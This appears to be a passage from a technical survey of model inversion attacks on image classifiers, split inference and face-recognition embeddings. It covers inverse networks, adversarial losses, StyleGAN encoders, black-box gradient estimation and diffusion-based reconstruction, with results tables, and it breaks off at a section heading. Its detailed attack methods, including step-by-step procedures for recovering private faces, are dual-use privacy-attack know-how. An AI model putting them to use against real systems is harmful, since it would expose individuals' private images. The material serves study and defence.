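*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) applied the method to split inference with an untrusted server. The server doesn't know the device's layers but can submit images to them and record the features, for instance because the owner offers the service to the public. The inverse network's architecture doesn't have to resemble that of the device's network, and He and colleagues deliberately used a different one. Training an inverse network is still the usual form of the attack. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) describes it as training a generator on auxiliary data to approximate the inverse of the device's layers.

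He et al. compared three kinds of auxiliary data: the private training images, different images from the same distribution, and random noise. They also ran a white-box search with a total-variation prior. The table gives PSNR in decibels, with SSIM in brackets, for a CIFAR-10 classifier split after its first, fourth or sixth convolutional layer.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
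| Inverse network, private training images | 49.88 (0.999) | 19.81 (0.694) | 15.42 (0.312) |
| Inverse network, other images from the same distribution | 49.02 (0.999) | 19.36 (0.680) | 13.95 (0.220) |
| Inverse network, random noise | 48.59 (1.000) | 12.79 (0.293) | 12.37 (0.044) |
| White-box search for each image | 37.59 (0.996) | 19.47 (0.694) | 13.38 (0.163) |

Even noise is good enough for training a network to invert the first layer's output, presumably because the features determine the pixels almost completely and there is only one inverse to learn. By the fourth layer, the network must also learn what photographs look like, which it can't do from noise. When trained on suitable images, it roughly matches the white-box search at layer 4 and slightly beats it at layer 6, even though the search uses the device's parameters. He et al. count an image with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable.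 By that standard, only the network trained on the private images succeeds at layer 6, and it does so narrowly.

The attack depends on obtaining pairs of inputs and outputs from the device's layers. A server that can't query the device must first build an imitation of those layers. In that case, He and colleagues ran a separate search for each image instead of training an inverse network. This reached only 12.74 decibels at layer 4, even with the private training images and the right architecture.

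### Why the images are blurry

Fix a response y and let m(y) = E[x | y], the average of all images that produce y, weighted by how common they are. Suppose the inverse network outputs some image c. Its expected squared error is

E[‖x − c‖² | y] = E[‖x − m(y)‖² | y] + ‖c − m(y)‖².

This follows from writing x − c as (x − m(y)) + (m(y) − c) and expanding the square. The cross term disappears because the deviations x − m(y) average to zero. The first squared term doesn't depend on c, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when c = m(y). A network that minimises squared error perfectly therefore returns the average, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

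If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the response, predicting 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.25. Guessing 0 or 1 at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Predicting grey therefore gives a lower average error, even though the pixel is never grey.

The same averaging produces blur in a row of pixels. Suppose five pixels cross the edge of a jaw, black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, and the response is consistent with four equally likely positions for the edge: after the first, second, third or fourth pixel. The second pixel is white in one case out of four, the third in two and the fourth in three. The average is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, a smooth ramp, although all four possible images have a sharp edge.

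The amount of blur thus indicates how much the response leaves open. It can vary across an image because, as Perera and colleagues note, features leave more uncertainty at some positions than at others. Colour behaves in the same way. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, which they computed from greyscale pictures. The inverse network usually coloured grass and sky correctly, since nearly all grass, for example, is green. Where many colours were plausible, as with people, it left some areas grey. It occasionally chose a wrong colour. So even a plain inverse network has a prior and adds detail that the response doesn't contain, but mostly where the training images agree.

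Averaging also explains an odd result in Yang and colleagues' truncation test. The network reconstructed a face photographed from the side as a frontal face when it was given 10 or 50 scores, and as a side view only when it was given 100. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to reduced overfitting. A simpler explanation is that more photographs match a shorter list of scores, and most of those photographs are frontal, so their average is too.

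The images from the m = 1 attack deserve particular caution for the same reason. The inverse network was trained only on strangers' faces, so its image of employee 417 is close to an average of the strangers whom the classifier misidentifies as employee 417. It may look like a convincing face without being that employee's. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later reported an attack accuracy below 2% for Yang and colleagues' method.

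Zhou, Zhu and colleagues blame the loss function, arguing that the features that identify a person contribute little to squared error. In a 64 × 64 image, for example, erasing a mole that covers four pixels and differs from the skin by 0.3 adds 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 to the error. Brightening the whole image by 0.02, which nobody would notice, adds 4,096 × 0.0004 ≈ 1.64. They add a second loss term that penalises reconstructions that a classifier assigns to the wrong class. Since black-box access provides no gradients, they compute this term on a copy of the target model, which they train on the same stored responses.

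### The price of a sharp image

The obvious alternative to the average is a sample from p(x | y), which is as sharp as a real image. Its expected error follows from the formula above. Let x̂ be a sample drawn independently of the true image x, given y. Both vary around the same average m(y), by the same amount, and their deviations are uncorrelated, so

E[‖x − x̂‖² | y] = E[‖x − m(y)‖² | y] + E[‖x̂ − m(y)‖² | y] = 2 · E[‖x − m(y)‖² | y].

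A perfect sample from p(x | y) has, on average, exactly twice the minimum squared error. In the single-pixel example, the two errors were 0.5 and 0.25. In the jaw example, the ramp has an average squared error of 0.625, and a randomly chosen sharp edge has 1.25. Doubling the error lowers the PSNR by 10 · log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.01 decibels. This gap is the same for any target model and any response that doesn't fully determine the image. An attack can therefore have a lower PSNR than a blurry inverse network and still be the better model of p(x | y).

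Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They consider any method that reconstructs an image from a degraded version of it, and a model's response can serve as the degraded version. Let p be the distribution of real images, q the distribution of the method's reconstructions, and d(p, q) a measure of the difference between the two. The best perceptual quality available at a given distortion is

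P(D) = min d(p, q) over all methods whose average distortion is at most D.

A lower P(D) means more realistic images. Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D grows, so allowing more distortion never reduces the achievable realism. For most common choices of d the curve is also convex, so it is steepest at low distortion, where a small further gain in accuracy greatly reduces realism. At high distortion, the last small gain in realism requires a large loss of accuracy.

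The result holds for every distortion measure, including SSIM and distances between a pretrained network's features, though the conflict can be milder for some measures than others. Like FID, d(p, q) compares only whole collections of images, so a method that returned random real photographs would score perfectly.

Choosing the most probable image doesn't avoid the problem either. Yang and colleagues describe this as their goal, although minimizing squared error leads to the average image. Blau and Michaeli tested the most probable image on noisy handwritten digits, in a collection where about one picture in eleven was blank. Each digit was drawn slightly differently, while all the blanks were identical, so the blank was by far the most common image. As the noise increased, the method returned more blanks, and the results were sharp but didn't resemble the collection.

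Perfect perceptual quality requires at most doubling the mean squared error, and some methods increase it by less. Suppose the private value x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the response is y = x + noise, with noise of the same variance. The best estimate is y/2, with an error of 0.5, but these estimates have a variance of only 0.5, so they cluster too tightly. Samples from p(x | y) have the correct variance of 1 and an error of 1. The estimate y/√2 also has a variance of 1, but its error is 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, only 0.7 decibels worse than the best estimate. Its error is lower than that of the samples because it gives one fixed answer for each response. It therefore matches the overall distribution of x but doesn't show the range of values that fit a particular y.

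Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 published methods for enlarging photographs fourfold. None combined the lowest distortion with the best perceptual quality, and the most realistic ones had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones. Among inversion papers, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) was the first to address the blur. It introduced an adversarial loss because earlier inverse networks averaged all potential reconstructions. The measured drop in accuracy from making reconstructions more realistic can be well under 3 decibels, and is about 1 decibel for Perera and colleagues' flow-matching attack on ConvNeXt features.

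### Lost information and weak inverse networks

Real inverse networks don't reach the exact average. Averaging the earlier formula over all responses splits the error of a network g into two parts:

E‖x − g(y)‖² = E‖x − m(y)‖² + E‖g(y) − m(y)‖².

The first part measures the uncertainty about the input that remains given the target model's response. No inverse network can reduce it, and a generative prior can only replace the resulting blur with a guess. The second part measures how far g's output is from the average. More training data or a better architecture can reduce it, and the response supports any detail gained this way. Both parts look like blur in a reconstruction, so an attacker who sees a soft jawline can't tell whether the response lacks the information to locate it or the network failed to extract that information.

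Changing the inverse network while keeping the target model fixed can partly separate the two sources of error. Yang and colleagues did this with a classifier trained on half of the FaceScrub images. An inverse network trained on the same half had an average reconstruction loss of 0.1072 on the other half. Adding CelebA to its training data cut the loss to 0.0083. The classifier and its responses hadn't changed, so at least 92% of the original loss came from the inverse network. The original network may have learned from unrepresentative responses, since classifiers tend to be overconfident on their own training images.

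In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues considered a malicious developer who trains the classifier and the inverse network together, so that the scores retain more of the image. This lowered the loss to 0.0085, no better than adding CelebA, so the unmodified classifier's scores already contained enough information for reconstructions of that quality. Joint training also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%.

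The table from He and colleagues supports the same interpretation. At layer 4, with the features unchanged, switching from random noise to the private training images raises the PSNR by 7 decibels, which means the squared error falls to about a fifth.

Recent inverse networks can still be improved. Perera and colleagues trained several on the same images and the same features from five vision models. On every model, FIA-Align had a PSNR 0.9 to 1.7 decibels higher than a plainer inverse network called DO, and an LPIPS lower by about a third or more. The gain in PSNR shows that DO was not returning the true average, since nothing can beat the average on squared error. The perception-distortion trade-off constrains only methods already close to the limit, so it didn't prevent FIA-Align from improving on DO in both measures at once.

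Measuring how much information is lost is harder, because a failed reconstruction may only mean that nobody has trained a good enough inverse network. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's own weights together with those of the inverse network, so that the pair learned to preserve images. With the same architecture, they could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. This showed that inverse networks of this size can produce sharp images, so they took the gap between these reconstructions and those from the original AlexNet as an estimate of what AlexNet discards when it learns to classify. The estimate is probably too high, because joint training also lets the features take a form that is easier to decode.

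## Adding GANs and other early generative models to the inverse network

Training an inverse network with squared pixel error encourages it to average possible images, which causes blur, so the first remedies changed the loss. Suppose a response shows that an image contains black and white stripes but not exactly where they lie. A reconstruction shifted by one stripe width looks right but is wrong at every pixel, while a plain grey image has half the Euclidean error. Dosovitskiy and Brox give this example in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, where they propose a loss that favours the stripes over the grey.

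### Adversarial and perceptual losses

For an image x with response y, the inverse network g minimises

L = λ₁ ‖C(g(y)) − C(x)‖² − λ₂ log D(g(y)) + λ₃ ‖g(y) − x‖²,

where the λs are weights. The first term is a perceptual loss. It compares the features that a pretrained network C computes for the two images, here at AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. These features change little when a stripe moves slightly, but a lot when the stripes dissolve into grey. The second term is an adversarial loss, in which a GAN-style discriminator D judges whether a reconstruction is a real photograph. The third term is the usual squared error.

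Dosovitskiy and Brox tested different combinations of loss terms while inverting AlexNet's sixth layer. Squared error alone gave blurry images. Adding only the adversarial loss made them sharp, but they no longer showed the objects in the photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry prediction satisfies both terms. Removing only the adversarial loss gave noisy images, since many unnatural images have almost the same features as a natural one. The method still worked when only squared error was removed, but training was less stable and artefacts appeared at the image borders.

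They measured error as a percentage of the average distance between two different test images. Moving from squared error alone to the full loss raised the pixel error from 46% to 55% but cut the error in AlexNet's features from 79% to 48%. The drop in feature error overstates the improvement, because AlexNet also supplied the perceptual loss. When a network trained on unlabelled video supplied that loss instead, the errors were 51% in pixels and 57% in features, so most of the improvement in feature error remained.

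*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, later found that distances between deep features match human judgements of similarity much better than PSNR or SSIM do. The three-part loss is now routine. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) uses absolute pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss to train decoders that turn the features of frozen encoders such as DINOv2 back into images. *RAE-AR* (2026) uses the same combination and calls it standard practice, and *One Layer Is Enough* (2025) trains its pixel decoder in a similar way. These decoders are parts of image generators, but an attacker could train the same kind of network to invert the same encoders.

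The average image gives the smallest achievable squared error, and an adversarial loss can't lower that minimum. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports lower errors for a GAN-based attack in some tests of a defence for split inference. The table gives the mean squared error on unseen images, averaged over seven models with other defences.

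| Dataset | Plain inverse network | GAN-based inverse network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0179 | 0.0185 |
| FaceScrub | 0.0079 | 0.0088 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0164 | 0.0153 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0120 | 0.0073 |

The paper reports an average of 0.088 for the GAN on FaceScrub, but the individual results it lists average 0.0088. The two attacks use the same decoder architecture, but Xia and colleagues trained the plain version for 50 epochs and the GAN version for 150. They also added a squared-error term to the GAN's loss because it reduced the error. The GAN's lower errors on TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 therefore show that the plain network had not yet learned to predict the average image on those datasets. Longer training may explain the lower errors, so they are not good evidence that an adversarial loss improves pixel accuracy.

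### Several images for one response

A network trained with the three-part loss still returns a single image for each response. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that adding random noise as an input doesn't produce variety, because each training response is paired with only one image and nothing in the loss rewards generating different ones.

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, modelled the whole distribution p(x | y). Their inverse model, based on PixelCNN++, generates an image one pixel at a time, from left to right and top to bottom. At each pixel it takes the response and all earlier pixels, predicts a probability for every possible value, and draws one. The probability of the complete image is the product

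p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | x₁, y) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, y) · …,

and training minimises −log p(x | y). Squared error is the special case in which p(x | y) is a Gaussian with equal variance at every pixel and no correlation between pixels. The autoregressive model can represent correlations. In the jaw example, once it has drawn white for the second pixel, it knows that the edge has passed and makes the remaining pixels white too.

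In one experiment, Nash and colleagues inverted a classifier for randomly shifted and distorted digits. The classifier pools its features over the whole image. Samples from their generative model showed clear digits in varying positions but with a consistent style and orientation, so the classifier had discarded position and kept style and orientation. A network trained with squared error returned smears, which couldn't have shown this on their own.

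Sharp samples don't necessarily fit the response, however. When Nash and colleagues passed samples back through a CIFAR-10 classifier, the features at its fully connected layer differed from the original's by 0.739 on average, compared with 0.528 for the nearest training images. At the second convolutional layer, the samples were closer than the training images, at 0.064 against 0.096. Sampling is also slow because the pixels are drawn one after another, and a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 of them while a 256 × 256 image has 65,536.

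Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, avoided the pixel-by-pixel procedure. They first trained an autoencoder, with perceptual and adversarial losses, to compress each image into a code c of 128 numbers. They then trained an invertible network t, whose calculation can run exactly backwards, to convert c into 128 other numbers, v = t(c; y), by minimising

½ ‖t(c; y)‖² − log |det J|,

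where J is the matrix of derivatives of t with respect to c. The first term pulls v towards zero, and the second stops the network from simply shrinking every code to zero. Together they make v resemble Gaussian noise that is independent of y, so v holds what the response leaves out. To invert a response, one draws v at random, runs t backwards to get a code, and decodes it. Each new v gives another image.

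Rombach and colleagues inverted the face-recognition network FaceNet, drawing 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The pose varied more when they inverted deeper layers, but glasses stayed in place at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet represents glasses as part of a person's identity. An attacker could also compare samples to judge which details to believe. A detail that changes between samples is invented, but one that stays fixed may come from the response or just be common to nearly all faces.

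Rombach and colleagues also compared their samples with those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's adversarial inverse network, using photographs of animals. At AlexNet's fifth layer the FID scores were close, at 23.6 for Rombach and colleagues and 25.2 for the older network. The scores were 26.4 and 36.1 at the last layer before the class probabilities, and 27.4 and 352.6 for the probabilities themselves. The older network's failure on probabilities may come from the tiny values that Yang and colleagues handled with logarithms. FID doesn't measure which method's images were closer to the originals.

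Both methods were used to interpret networks, and Perera and colleagues note that the main focus of research has since moved away from interpretation. Recent black-box attacks that need samples use diffusion or flow models.

### Ginver

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ginver*, attacked split inference from a server that has collected users' features but none of their images. "Generative" in the paper's subtitle means that the trained network also works on new inputs; the attack contains no GAN. Without the images, the server can't compute a pixel error. It runs each reconstruction through the device's layers f and compares features instead:

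loss = ‖f(g(y)) − y‖² + λ · TV(g(y)),

where TV is total variation. The weight λ is close to zero for early layers and rises to 3 for deep ones. Unlike squared pixel error, the first term doesn't pull g towards the average image, because every image with features y scores zero. But it can't distinguish between those images either, so the smoothness term decides, and reconstructions from deep layers still lack detail.

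With white-box access, the server computes the gradient of this loss directly. With black-box access it can only query the device's layers, so it estimates the gradient from small changes to the reconstruction x̂:

gradient ≈ (1 / nσ) · Σ δᵢ · d(x̂ + σδᵢ).

Here d is the feature mismatch, the δᵢ are n = 50 random noise patterns in opposite pairs, and σ is 0.001. For a single pixel with δ = 1 and δ = −1, suppose the mismatch is 0.502 when the pixel rises by 0.001 and 0.498 when it falls by the same amount. The estimate is (0.502 − 0.498) / 0.002 = 2, so the pixel should become darker. The server then uses ordinary backpropagation to adjust the weights of g, which it owns.

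In the white-box tests, the median SSIM at the last convolutional layer was 0.703 on CIFAR-10 and 0.651 on FaceScrub. Reconstructing 100 CIFAR-10 images from that layer took 0.68 seconds, compared with 445.56 seconds for He and colleagues' search. The black-box version had an SSIM above 0.8 at the fourth layer, but its images from the last layer were unclear. Its fourth-layer result was far better than that of He and colleagues' noise-trained inverse network on a similar classifier. Neither method needs auxiliary images.

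Ginver uses many queries instead of auxiliary images. Yin and colleagues set aside 12% of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images to supply training features. At 50 queries per reconstruction, a single pass over those 7,200 examples takes 360,000 queries, whereas a conventional inverse network needs one query per training image in total. The training features came from the same dataset as the test images, so the experiments don't show how well Ginver works when users' images are of a different kind.

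### From scores to StyleGAN codes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction Exposes Your Face*, combined training-based inversion with a pretrained StyleGAN that stays fixed. Their attack, P2I, needs only a face classifier's scores. It trains an encoder to turn those scores into a StyleGAN style code of 18 vectors with 512 numbers each, and the generator turns the code into a face. To reconstruct employee 417, the attacker proceeds as follows:

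1. Submit public faces to the classifier and, for each employee, keep those with the highest scores for that employee. Add the same number of synthetic faces, chosen in the same way.
2. Train the encoder on the logarithms of the scores, so that the generator reproduces the face behind each set of scores. The loss combines pixel error and LPIPS with an identity loss, which compares features from the face-recognition model ArcFace, and a similar term from a network that labels the parts of a face.
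3. Take the public faces that the classifier assigns to employee 417, raise their scores for 417 slightly, encode them, and average the codes, giving more weight to higher scores.

The attacker could instead enter a score of 1 for employee 417 and 0 for everyone else, as Yang and colleagues did. With that input, P2I's attack accuracy was 2% or less on each of three datasets, compared with 82%, 59% and 49% with averaged codes. Averaging causes no blur here because StyleGAN turns an average code into a sharp face.

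When the public and private faces both came from CelebA, P2I reached 71.5% to 86.5% accuracy on three classifiers, and Yang and colleagues' inverse network reached 4% to 11%. RLB-MI, a black-box search that uses reinforcement learning, reached 66% to 80%, but it needed 36 million queries to attack 300 people, compared with 130,000 for P2I. With public faces from FFHQ, P2I's accuracy fell to between 35% and 50%.

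P2I's main advantage is its low query count. LOKT, a label-only attack, scored 87% to 94% in the CelebA tests but used 12.66 million queries. When Liu and colleagues limited LOKT's queries, it scored 45% to 60%.

### What a fixed generator can't reproduce

A fixed generator G can output only the images that some code w produces. For a private photograph x, the error of any encoder is therefore at least

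min ‖G(w) − x‖ over all codes w.

P2I's codes contain 9,216 numbers, about a twentieth as many as a 256 × 256 colour image, so the generator covers only a small part of the space of images. If no code produces a particular scar, better training of the encoder can't recover it. The generator also has to suit the subject of the images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used a StyleGAN2 trained on dogs for its tests on dog photographs.

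Some per-image searches loosen this limit by also adjusting the generator's internal features. Liu and colleagues tried a similar change in P2I, where the encoder replaced one of the generator's layers with predicted features. Attack accuracy fell from 49% to 45%, so the change didn't help when the encoder received only scores.

An inverse network trained from scratch isn't limited to the images a fixed generator can produce. *DiffMI* (2025) compared such a network with other attacks on face embeddings. The network recovered identities slightly more often than the paper's own diffusion search, and both clearly beat the GAN-based methods. The network needed 6.4 million queries and worked only against ArcFace. The attacks differ in more than their generators, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from StyleGAN's limited range.

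A fixed generator also hides the encoder's mistakes. When Liu and colleagues removed the identity loss, attack accuracy fell from 49% to 3%, but LPIPS improved slightly, from 0.271 to 0.263. The encoder was producing codes for the wrong people, and StyleGAN still turned them into convincing faces. An attacker without a photograph of the target could not see the error, whereas the blur in a plain inverse network's output at least shows that the face is uncertain.

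## Diffusion models conditioned on features and embeddings

A fixed generator limits an attack to images it can already produce. An attacker can avoid this limit by training the generator on the target model's responses. The attacker collects pairs of images and responses, as for an ordinary inverse network, and trains a diffusion model on the images with the responses as its condition. To reconstruct a private image, the attacker starts from noise and supplies the intercepted response at every sampling step.

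### How denoising avoids the average

Kansy, Raël and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion*, derive this training loss from the squared error of an ordinary inverse network g. Let x̃ = x + e be a noisy copy of the image x. Adding and subtracting x̃ changes nothing except the sign inside the square, so

‖x − g(y)‖² = ‖(x̃ − x) − (x̃ − g(y))‖² = ‖e − (x̃ − g(y))‖².

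The term x̃ − g(y) is an estimate of the noise. Kansy and colleagues replace it with a network ê(x̃, y, t), which gives the loss of a conditional diffusion model. The replacement matters, although they call the two losses equivalent, because g takes only the response y as input, while ê also takes the noisy image x̃.

Both networks still learn averages. An ordinary inverse network averages all the images that fit y, whereas the diffusion model averages only those that fit both y and the current noisy image. Suppose the response leaves a pixel equally likely to be −1 (black) or 1 (white). The ordinary network predicts 0, which is grey. The diffusion model's best prediction is

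tanh(√aₜ · xₜ / (1 − aₜ)),

where aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. If the noisy pixel is 0.5, the prediction is 0.003 at step 1,000, 0.64 at step 250, and above 0.999 once aₜ has risen to 0.9. The sampler therefore begins with the same grey as the inverse network and gradually settles on white. In a whole image, the noisy pixels along a jaw come to favour one position for its edge, and the blur disappears.

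The network learns to use the response y, although the loss does not require it, because a very noisy image contains little evidence about the original. The response therefore helps most in the early sampling steps.

### DIA

In 2024, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *DIA*, used this method against split inference. Their attacker is a server that can query the device's layers but doesn't know their architecture or weights. Training repeats four steps:

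1. Draw an auxiliary image x₀, a step t from 1 to 1,000, and Gaussian noise e.
2. Query the device's layers for the features y, and mix x₀ with e to form the noisy image xₜ.
3. Pass y through a small encoder c, which enlarges the features to the size of the image.
4. Adjust the encoder and the denoising network to reduce ‖e − ê(xₜ, c(y), t)‖².

To reconstruct an input, the server draws pure noise x₁₀₀₀ and computes, for t = 1,000 down to 1,

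xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ · ê(xₜ, c(y), t) / √(1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · e′.

Here βₜ is the variance of the noise for step t, and e′ is fresh noise, which the last step omits. At step 250, βₜ is about 0.005. If a pixel's value is 0.089 and the network predicts noise of −0.5, the first term moves the pixel to 0.093, and the second adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. Each step barely changes the image, so later steps can correct its errors.

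The starting noise is unrelated to the private image, so any accurate detail about it has to come from the features. DIA's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. The simplest way to supply the features is to stack c(y) on the noisy input image as extra channels. Chen and colleagues found that this often produced obvious artefacts, and suspected that the features lose influence as data passes through the U-Net, especially while it enlarges the image.

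They therefore added a companion network that processes only the features. It has a layer to match each shrinking or enlarging layer of the U-Net, and the U-Net receives the outputs of both layers in each pair. This keeps the features available at every resolution, including in the late stages that produce fine detail.

### DIA on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's 32 × 32-pixel images. They trained DIA on 40,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, then repeated the training with 40,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, after removing 35 categories that might overlap with CIFAR-10. All test images came from the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives PSNR in decibels. The two older attacks, He and colleagues' inverse network and a later enhanced version, used CIFAR-10 as auxiliary data.

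| Target model and split | He and colleagues | Enhanced network | DIA, CIFAR-10 | DIA, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, layer 4 | 23.38 | 24.31 | 31.77 | 31.42 |
| CNN, layer 6 | 19.50 | 19.63 | 19.84 | 19.50 |
| ResNet-18, block 1 | 24.67 | 24.94 | 29.07 | 28.79 |
| ResNet-18, block 2 | 22.53 | 24.50 | 28.30 | 25.91 |
| Vision transformer, block 3 | 21.43 | 24.95 | 40.64 | 39.69 |
| Vision transformer, block 6 | 21.36 | 24.80 | 27.78 | 38.58 |
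| Vision transformer, block 9 | 21.26 | 24.96 | 27.93 | 37.41 |

At layer 4 of the CNN, a plain convolutional network, DIA's squared error is less than a fifth of the best older attack's, but at layer 6 it is only 5% lower. This is probably because the features at layer 4 nearly determine the image, so a better attack can recover much more of it, while by layer 6 many different images produce nearly the same features, so the diffusion model can't reliably recover the private one. The number of feature values is a poor guide to how much information is lost. Layer 6 outputs 8,192 numbers, more than the image's 3,072, but the network's earlier operations have already removed details that distinguish one image from another.

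A perfect sample from p(x | y) has a PSNR about 3 decibels below that of the average image. DIA's lead of 7.5 decibels at layer 4 therefore means that the older networks were far from the best average, and much of their blur came from weak decoding. The lead doesn't show that diffusion was responsible, because Chen and colleagues did not train the same U-Net with plain squared error. A larger network may explain part of the gain. They also measured only PSNR, SSIM and squared error, none of which would clearly show an improvement in realism at layer 6, where a generative model should help realism most. SSIM did rise at that layer, from 0.435 to 0.504.

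Two of the vision-transformer results are hard to believe. At blocks 6 and 9, training on Tiny-ImageNet gave a PSNR about 10 decibels higher than training on CIFAR-10, although the test images came from CIFAR-10. The same thing happened at block 9 of a larger transformer (40.17 decibels against 27.33). Chen and colleagues don't explain these results. The SSIM values hardly differ (0.966 and 0.974 at block 6), so the models trained on CIFAR-10 may have shifted the overall brightness or colour. A uniform brightness error of 4% would limit PSNR to 28 decibels but barely change SSIM. Either way, these results don't show that unrelated auxiliary data are better.

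The transformer's features still leak a great deal. DIA reached 37 decibels at block 9 with auxiliary images from another dataset. The transformer divides each image into 64 patches of 48 colour values and keeps 192 numbers per patch at every block. Chen and colleagues attribute the leak to this lack of downsampling and to the transformer having fewer nonlinear layers. The enhanced inverse network scored close to 25 decibels at all three blocks, which suggests that it was limited by its own capacity rather than by the features.

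Chen and colleagues also tested cross-attention, the usual way to supply a text prompt, in place of the companion network. Cross-attention lets each image position draw on every part of the condition. It did much worse than the companion network, with 15.67 decibels at ResNet-18's first block. But the comparison is weak, because that score is 9 decibels below that of He and colleagues' simple network, so the cross-attention version had probably failed to learn to use the features at all. Chen and colleagues report no scores for the simpler method of stacking features at the input.

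### FeatInv

DIA learns what images look like from its 40,000 auxiliary images. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead starts from MiniSD, a version of Stable Diffusion that generates 256 × 256 images. It is meant to show what classifiers represent, so it looks for natural images with matching features and doesn't aim to recover the exact photograph. An attacker could train the same model from the same kind of pairs.

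FeatInv attaches a ControlNet, a trainable copy of parts of a diffusion model, to MiniSD. The ControlNet takes an extra input and adds its outputs to those of the original model, whose weights stay frozen. The connecting layers start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like MiniSD, and random new weights can't damage what MiniSD has learned.

The extra input is the classifier's last feature map before pooling. For ResNet50, this is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 values per position. FeatInv enlarges the grid to 32 × 32 by interpolation, and then a small convolutional network converts the values at each position to the 320 values that MiniSD uses internally. MiniSD also needs a text prompt, so every image gets the same generic one. Training uses ImageNet and the ordinary noise-prediction loss, and generating an image takes 50 sampling steps.

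Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet validation images for each of three classifiers. They also trained versions that received only the feature map's average over all positions, which removes its spatial layout. In the table, feature similarity is the median cosine similarity between the features of the original and those of the reconstruction. "Same class" is the share of reconstructions that the classifier gives the same top class as the original.

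| Classifier and input | Feature similarity | Same class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full map | 0.40 | 63% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt, full map | 0.61 | 76% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2, full map | 0.57 | 81% | 11.56 |
| ResNet50, average only | 0.09 | 22% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt, average only | 0.18 | 18% | 31.01 |
| SwinV2, average only | 0.14 | 23% | 36.21 |

The full maps give much better results on every measure. Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 often match the original's layout and colours, although neither classifier was trained to preserve them. Those from ResNet50 usually have the right composition but less accurate colours and textures.

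Even so, the images are only approximate samples from p(x | y). These classifiers are deterministic, so a true sample would reproduce the features exactly, with a similarity of 1. Resizing between MiniSD and the classifiers may account for some of the gap. The class match is also a lenient test. When Neukirch and colleagues gave MiniSD only a class name, ResNet50 recognised 68% of the resulting images, compared with 63% for FeatInv. Perera and colleagues later found that FeatInv had much lower pixel accuracy than plain inverse networks.

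Tests with other classifiers are more encouraging. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt assigned the expected class to 77% and 79% of the images reconstructed from SwinV2's features, close to SwinV2's own 81%. The images therefore contain features that several networks recognise, rather than merely exploiting quirks of SwinV2.

FeatInv also provides better evidence than DIA about how to supply features to the diffusion model. When Neukirch and colleagues replaced interpolation and convolution with a cross-attention encoder for SwinV2, feature similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and FID worsened from 11.56 to 22.72. FeatInv and DIA both worked best when each feature stayed aligned with its part of the image.

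### Training on face embeddings

A face embedding is a single vector, often of 512 numbers, and no entry corresponds to a particular part of the image. Kansy and colleagues' model, ID3PM, handles this by passing the vector through one fully connected layer and adding the result to the signal that encodes the current noise level. Every block of the U-Net receives this signal, so the identity influences the whole image.

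ID3PM is a diffusion model trained on 69,000 faces from FFHQ and their embeddings, using only the noise-prediction loss. The loss has no term that rewards matching an identity, but the embedding contains information about features such as face shape, which helps the model predict the noise. The model generates 64 × 64 images, and a separate diffusion model enlarges them to 256 × 256 without using the embedding.

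For a tenth of the training examples, Kansy and colleagues replaced the embedding with zeros, so the same network also learned to denoise faces in general. At sampling time they combine its two predictions:

ê = ê(xₜ, 0, t) + s · (ê(xₜ, y, t) − ê(xₜ, 0, t)).

This is classifier-free guidance, and s is the guidance scale. If the general prediction for a pixel is 0.2 and the identity-specific one is 0.3, then s = 1 gives 0.3 and s = 2 gives 0.4. A scale above 1 exaggerates what distinguishes this person's face from others. Raising s from 1 to 3 reduced the distance between the ArcFace embeddings of the original and the reconstruction from 0.291 to 0.239. But the reconstructions also varied less in pose and expression, so they were no longer faithful samples from p(x | y).

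### Scoring an identity

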